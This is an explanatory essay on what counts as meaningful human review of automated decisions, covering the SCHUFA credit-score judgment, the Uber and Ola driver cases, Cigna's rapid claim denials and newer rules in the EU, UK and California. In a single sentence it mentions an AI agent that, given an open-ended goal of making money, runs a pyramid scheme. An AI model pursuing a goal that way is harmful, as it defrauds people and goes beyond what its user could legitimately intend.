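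Automation has a similar effect. In a 2012 study by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, participants supervised a simulated flight at four levels of automation and had to avoid other aircraft. As the autopilot did more of the work, participants judged the interval between their action and its result to be longer and said they felt less in control.

A RentAHuman worker differs from these participants because nobody stands beside her and she picked the job herself, so she may feel as much in control as any freelancer. The measure is also open to doubt, because binding may partly reflect a belief that one event caused another. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found in 2019 that people judged the interval as shorter even when they only watched a virtual hand press the button.

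Even a perfect measure of the feeling of agency wouldn't tell us who is responsible. In the 2018 experiment, the commander and the person at the key both felt less agency, but the victim got the same shock. If responsibility depended on the feeling, two people could reduce their total responsibility for a shock by dividing the work between them.

The feeling can also be too strong. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and an assistant moved a computer pointer together. Sometimes the assistant secretly forced it to stop on a picture. Participants were more inclined to think they had intended the stop if they had just heard the picture's name, even though they were not to blame for it.

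Responsibility depends on what people could do, what they knew and what they could have found out. The photographer may feel entirely in control of her evening's work and still bear no guilt for the burglary. The man who told his AI agent to make lots of money may feel that the pyramid scheme has nothing to do with him, but he set the goal and put no limits on it.

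## What counts as a human decision in law after the SCHUFA judgment

Courts applying the criminal law on innocent agents look for the person who planned a harmful act, but under European data-protection law they have to determine whether a person made a decision at all. People have additional rights when software alone makes a decision that affects them, so companies have a reason to involve a human. Courts then have to work out what that human did.

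### Article 22 and a refused loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

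The article has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the first and third exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

The leading case on Article 22 began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay, assuming that they will behave like others with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret.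 It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

After the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on it.

### When the score is the decision

The CJEU answered yes on December 7, 2023. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) divides Article 22 into three conditions, all of which must hold:

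1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects her to a similar degree.

The regulation doesn't define "decision". The judges read the word broadly, partly because the preamble says a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that it could cover a calculated probability. The second condition was easy to settle because nobody disputed that software produced the score.

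For the third condition, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that when a consumer applied for a loan, a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the consumer significantly, even though the bank, rather than SCHUFA, sent the refusal.

By treating the score as a decision in its own right, the judges made SCHUFA responsible for a step in which it had no human reviewer. If they had looked only at the bank's refusal, the case would have depended on whether a bank employee had meaningfully reviewed the file. What bank employees do still matters, because the score counts as a decision only if they nearly always follow it.

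The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the court had held that only the bank made a decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Two companies could then have divided the work so that neither owed the person an explanation.

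The ruling still allows credit scores, but a score on which lenders draw strongly needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law supplied one, because the relevant provision regulated how scores are used but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but said that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

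### What would show that a bank "draws strongly" on a score

The CJEU set no threshold for "strongly". The judges took their description of the bank's practice from the referring court (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so courts in later cases will need their own evidence of the practices at issue.

A bank's refusal rate for applicants with low scores can overstate how much the score affects its decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 such applicants. Many of them may also have low incomes or large debts, and the bank might have refused 90 of them without seeing a score.

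It is better to compare people just above and just below the bank's cut-off. If the cut-off is 600, applicants who score 598 and 602 should be very similar in other respects. If the bank lends to 80% of those just above the cut-off and 4% of those just below it, the score probably explains most of the difference. If the figures are 80% and 74%, the cut-off has much less effect.

This test fails if a bank has no cut-off and becomes more reluctant to lend as scores fall. An investigator could instead give loan officers copies of the same files with different scores and see how many decisions change. The investigator could also check the bank's written policy and any records of who may depart from the score, how often they do so and why. If a clerk can approve a low-scoring applicant only by asking head office for an exception, and head office never grants one, the score determines the outcome.

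Low and high scores may also influence a decision to different degrees. A bank could refuse everyone below 600 and then study the remaining applications carefully. Its overall records would show plenty of human judgment, but none of it would have helped OQ. The relevant evidence is therefore how the bank treats applicants with low scores like hers. For comparison, Allegheny County's hotline workers screened in about two-thirds of the reports that their tool flagged as mandatory, which is well short of "almost all cases".

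The test is awkward for credit agencies because it depends on their customers' behaviour. The same score could count as a decision at one bank and as advice at another. An agency could require its customers to report how they use scores, but a contractual promise that staff will consider every case wouldn't show that they do.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases about human review. Drivers supported by a British union had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to find out how software assigned rides, set prices and estimated the probability of fraud. Some also wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts.

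The case about closed accounts involved four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, describes the procedure as Uber presented it. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of a risk team then examined each flagged account, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal. According to the law firm De Clercq, both employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account. In 2021, the district court had accepted this procedure as meaningful human intervention.

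Uber's procedure looks better on paper than a single clerk with a confirm key, and the appeal judges didn't dispute that its risk team existed. But they found that Uber hadn't shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The quotation comes from Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the judges had no examples or figures showing that it had spoken to suspended drivers before deciding whether to deactivate them permanently.

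The judges found that Uber had broken Article 22 by closing three of the four drivers' accounts through solely automated decisions. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver in person before closing his account, and the judges thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The interview is good evidence of human involvement, but it doesn't prove that it could have changed the outcome. An employee can listen to a driver and still follow the software. Records of how many drivers the team cleared would be more informative. If the team had examined 1,000 fraud signals and restored 300 accounts after hearing from the drivers, Uber could have shown that review made a difference. If the team had restored only two, the software's signal would look much like SCHUFA's score. Only Uber could have produced such figures, so it seems fair that the lack of evidence counted against it.

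In the Ola case, the appeal court treated a fraud probability score as an automated decision, which partly anticipated SCHUFA. But Ola both calculated the score and acted on it, so the case didn't raise the CJEU's concern about a gap in legal protection when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

The rulings also show an odd effect of making the right to an explanation depend on full automation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the Amsterdam judges limited the right to decisions covered by Article 22. Where it applied, the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and their relative weights, in general terms but in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber had interviewed one driver, which gave him a chance to speak before the decision, but because of that interview he lost the right to an explanation that the other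 three kept.

Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data-protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that wasn't fully automated. This seems sensible, because a driver may need to know how software influenced the employee who dismissed him. Under the narrower reading, a company can add a modest amount of real review and avoid explaining the software, even if the software still has the most influence on the decision.

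Uber and Ola had also argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. According to Metikoš, the judges replied that protecting secrets could justify withholding some information but not all of it. The CJEU took a similar position in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

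Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports that Uber maintained human teams had reviewed the decisions.

### The €825 million fine

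In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human-rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French authority, CNIL, worked with the Dutch one and summarises the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated others with low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention".

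Uber denies part of this and plans to appeal. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. The company also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out the fraud suspensions and the rest of the period the case covers, 2018 to 2022.

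Automatically suspending an Uber driver who seems to be cheating passengers may be justified, because waiting for a person to review the case would let any fraud continue. But the driver loses income from the moment Uber blocks his account, so even a temporary suspension can affect him significantly. Prompt human review afterwards would reduce the harm, but it would not make the original suspension a human decision.

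Passengers gave the low ratings, so people were involved from the start. But each passenger judged one ride, and none decided that the driver should lose his job. Human judgments in the data therefore don't make the resulting decision a human one.

A separate collective action now challenges Uber's software for offering rides and setting pay. The summons, Rechtspraak's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber makes unlawful automated decisions and trained its algorithms on drivers' data without the right to do so. Publication of the summons does not mean that a court has accepted these allegations. If a court finds that a single ride offer significantly affects a driver, Article 22 would apply to decisions that Uber makes so many times a day that a human could hardly review each one.

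### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors signed every denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The investigation described a system called PxDx, which compared a patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When the two didn't match, the system passed the claim to a doctor for denial.

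Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used this process to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues could submit 50 denials at a time in ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that matched codes without artificial intelligence and sped up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. Cigna also said that the tool denied nobody care because it was used only after treatment, and that in many cases patients didn't have to pay the bill.

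Some of this is a good defence against the charge that an algorithm was practising medicine. Comparing two codes doesn't require much clinical judgment, and a doctor's office can correct a wrong code and resubmit the claim. A rejected bill for a blood test also does less damage than a rejected operation.

But the defence doesn't show that the doctors decided anything. If the codes alone determined the outcome, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds confirming the mismatch added nothing to it. Her signature was useful to the insurer because many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Under a test like Article 22, it also doesn't matter whether PxDx counts as AI, because the test covers any automated processing.

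The GDPR doesn't govern these American claims, but the SCHUFA test can be applied to them as a thought experiment. As far as the reporting shows, the software's result led to a denial in almost all the cases that reached a doctor. It is harder to say whether a denial affects the patient significantly. A large unpaid bill probably would, while a small charge that the clinic absorbs might not.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in a federal court in California in July 2023, patients argued, among other things, that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and let other claims proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna had departed from the wording of the plans. Because a ruling at that stage assumes that the patients' allegations are true, it didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had worked or whether the denials were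 unlawful.

The patients need to prove something different from the Uber drivers, who relied on a general right against automated decisions. The patients rely mainly on promises in their insurance plans and on the duties of those who run the plans, so another insurer might avoid the same claim by wording its plans differently.

### What newer rules require of the reviewer

Since the SCHUFA judgment, legislators have tried to describe the human reviewer more precisely. Some rules require a company to give the reviewer the means to intervene, while others require it to show that she used her judgment.

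Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes the first approach. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

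These requirements closely match the first two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access. The reference to automation bias relates to the third, self-control, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and a warning in a training course wouldn't help a clerk with four hundred files a day. Article 14 has no equivalent of the fourth condition, that the overseer must want to reduce the relevant risks.

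For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a second person or a minimum review time. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the duties apply, a bank customer in OQ's position has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

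The AI Act also narrows the gap that Metikoš identified. He was writing about a draft that gave affected people no right to an explanation. Article 86 of the final version added one for significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if the decision isn't fully automated. A refused borrower could therefore ask what role the score played even if a clerk had properly reviewed her file.

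The European Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate package published in November 2025. One would rewrite the right as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. This might seem like a matter of style, since the exceptions stay the same. The other would let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision, which would make it easier for a lender to use the contract exception. Both changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to take effect.

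Britain has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with provisions that took effect on February 5, 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

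The Act's only guidance on what makes involvement meaningful is that companies must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can add detail through regulations, which could exclude rubber-stamping or declare that some minimal form of review is enough.

California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, healthcare and work. A company is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. The rules took effect in January 2026, and companies already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

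The table compares the four laws. The GDPR entries draw on guidance from European data-protection authorities, since Article 22 itself doesn't describe the reviewer.

| Law | Required knowledge | Required authority | Timing of the human role | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The relevant data, and the competence to judge them | To change the decision | Before the decision; on request afterwards under some exceptions | Since May 2018 |
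| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, its output, and automation bias | To disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | While the system is in use | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not specified | Not specified | While taking the decision, or on request afterwards | Since February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | How to use the output, and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Before the decision; on appeal in some cases | By January 2027 |

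A reviewer like Cigna's would fail the Californian test, since nobody can analyse a claim and a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. She could more easily satisfy a literal reading of Article 14, because an insurer could train her and give her a button that reverses a denial, then send her so many claims that she never presses it. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could object that hers isn't, but would need records of how she worked.

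California's rules may also miss many decisions by insurers and banks, because the underlying privacy law exempts much of the medical and financial data that federal laws protect. A separate Californian statute on health insurance, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also requires AI tools used in the process to use information about the patient's own history and circumstances.

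The privacy rules apply to dismissals, as well as to hiring, pay and suspension. An employer that lets software dismiss people without human involvement must notify them beforehand and give them access to information about the decision. It must also let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The rules don't ban automated dismissal. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have forbidden employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss workers.

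### Green's objection to oversight rules

All these rules are based on the assumption that a suitably informed and empowered person will improve the decision. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies calling for human oversight, including bans on solely automated decisions, requirements that officials keep their discretion, and requirements that human involvement be meaningful.

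He argues that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell which is which. Even so, he argues, the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system. An agency can answer worries about errors or discrimination by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that it sells only advice. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame for a problem that the agency created by buying the system.

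SCHUFA's statement that its customers made the decisions fits this description well, although SCHUFA is a private company and Green writes about governments. Uber's reliance on its Kraków team also fits it well. Approval fatigue among Claude Code users suggests that even people with full authority to refuse may stop checking.

The first step is weaker as a general claim. Allegheny County's workers noticed many wrong scores, and the MASAI trial's radiologists rejected hundreds of false alarms. Green could accept both examples, because he doesn't say that oversight always fails. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight will work in the setting where it will be used. The public can then review that justification, and a democratic body must approve it before the system goes into use.

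This would move much of the effort earlier. A county would have to test the official and the tool together first, rather than rely on a tired official to correct a bad tool's errors in each case. For a simple test, the county could plant known errors among ordinary files, as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands, and measure how many its staff catch. But a trial lasting a few weeks may not predict how people behave after years of routine, and a legislature may approve a poor system anyway.

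### Review as a way to contest and to answer

One reply to Green is that accuracy was never the only reason to involve a person. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make this argument in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which lists roles besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, treating the affected individual with dignity, and slowing down a process that would otherwise run too fast. A policy can fail at one of these and succeed at another, so legislators need to say which they want.

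The right to contest a decision is the strongest example. A reviewer who handles a complaint is in a better position than a clerk who confirms proposed refusals all day. She sees fewer cases, she knows something may be wrong with each one, and the applicant can supply facts that neither the software nor the clerk had. OQ could have pointed to the entries she believed were false. Green's evidence about people who supervise a steady stream of output therefore counts less against appeals.

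Appeals have a serious weakness, though, because most people don't make them. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 30,000 claims and patients appeal 5% of them. Even if the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 28,500 wrong denials remain. The patients who appeal may also have more time and education, so even a perfect appeals process could leave the others worse off.

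People also need an explanation to appeal a decision effectively. Metikoš notes that several scholars, as well as European data-protection authorities, derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest, since people can't challenge grounds they don't know. An applicant who can appeal to a sympathetic officer but isn't told the company's reasons therefore has much less protection than it seems.

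The other reply is that someone should be there to answer for the result. A refused borrower can question a loan officer, and a court can call her as a witness. But the person who signs may, like Cigna's doctors, know almost nothing about how the decision was made, and making her answer for it could turn her into a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues tie answerability to an earlier opportunity to take precautions, which suggests that whoever chose the software, set the threshold and decided how many files each clerk would get should answer for the result.

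On this point, the SCHUFA judgment supports Green's argument more than most oversight rules do. The CJEU didn't let a human decision at the bank excuse the agency from explaining its score. It put that duty on the agency, which had designed the calculation and could change it. But some of the problem Green describes remains, because the agency may escape Article 22 altogether if the bank can show real human discretion. A court would then have to examine whether that discretion made any difference to people with low scores, which would require the bank's records.
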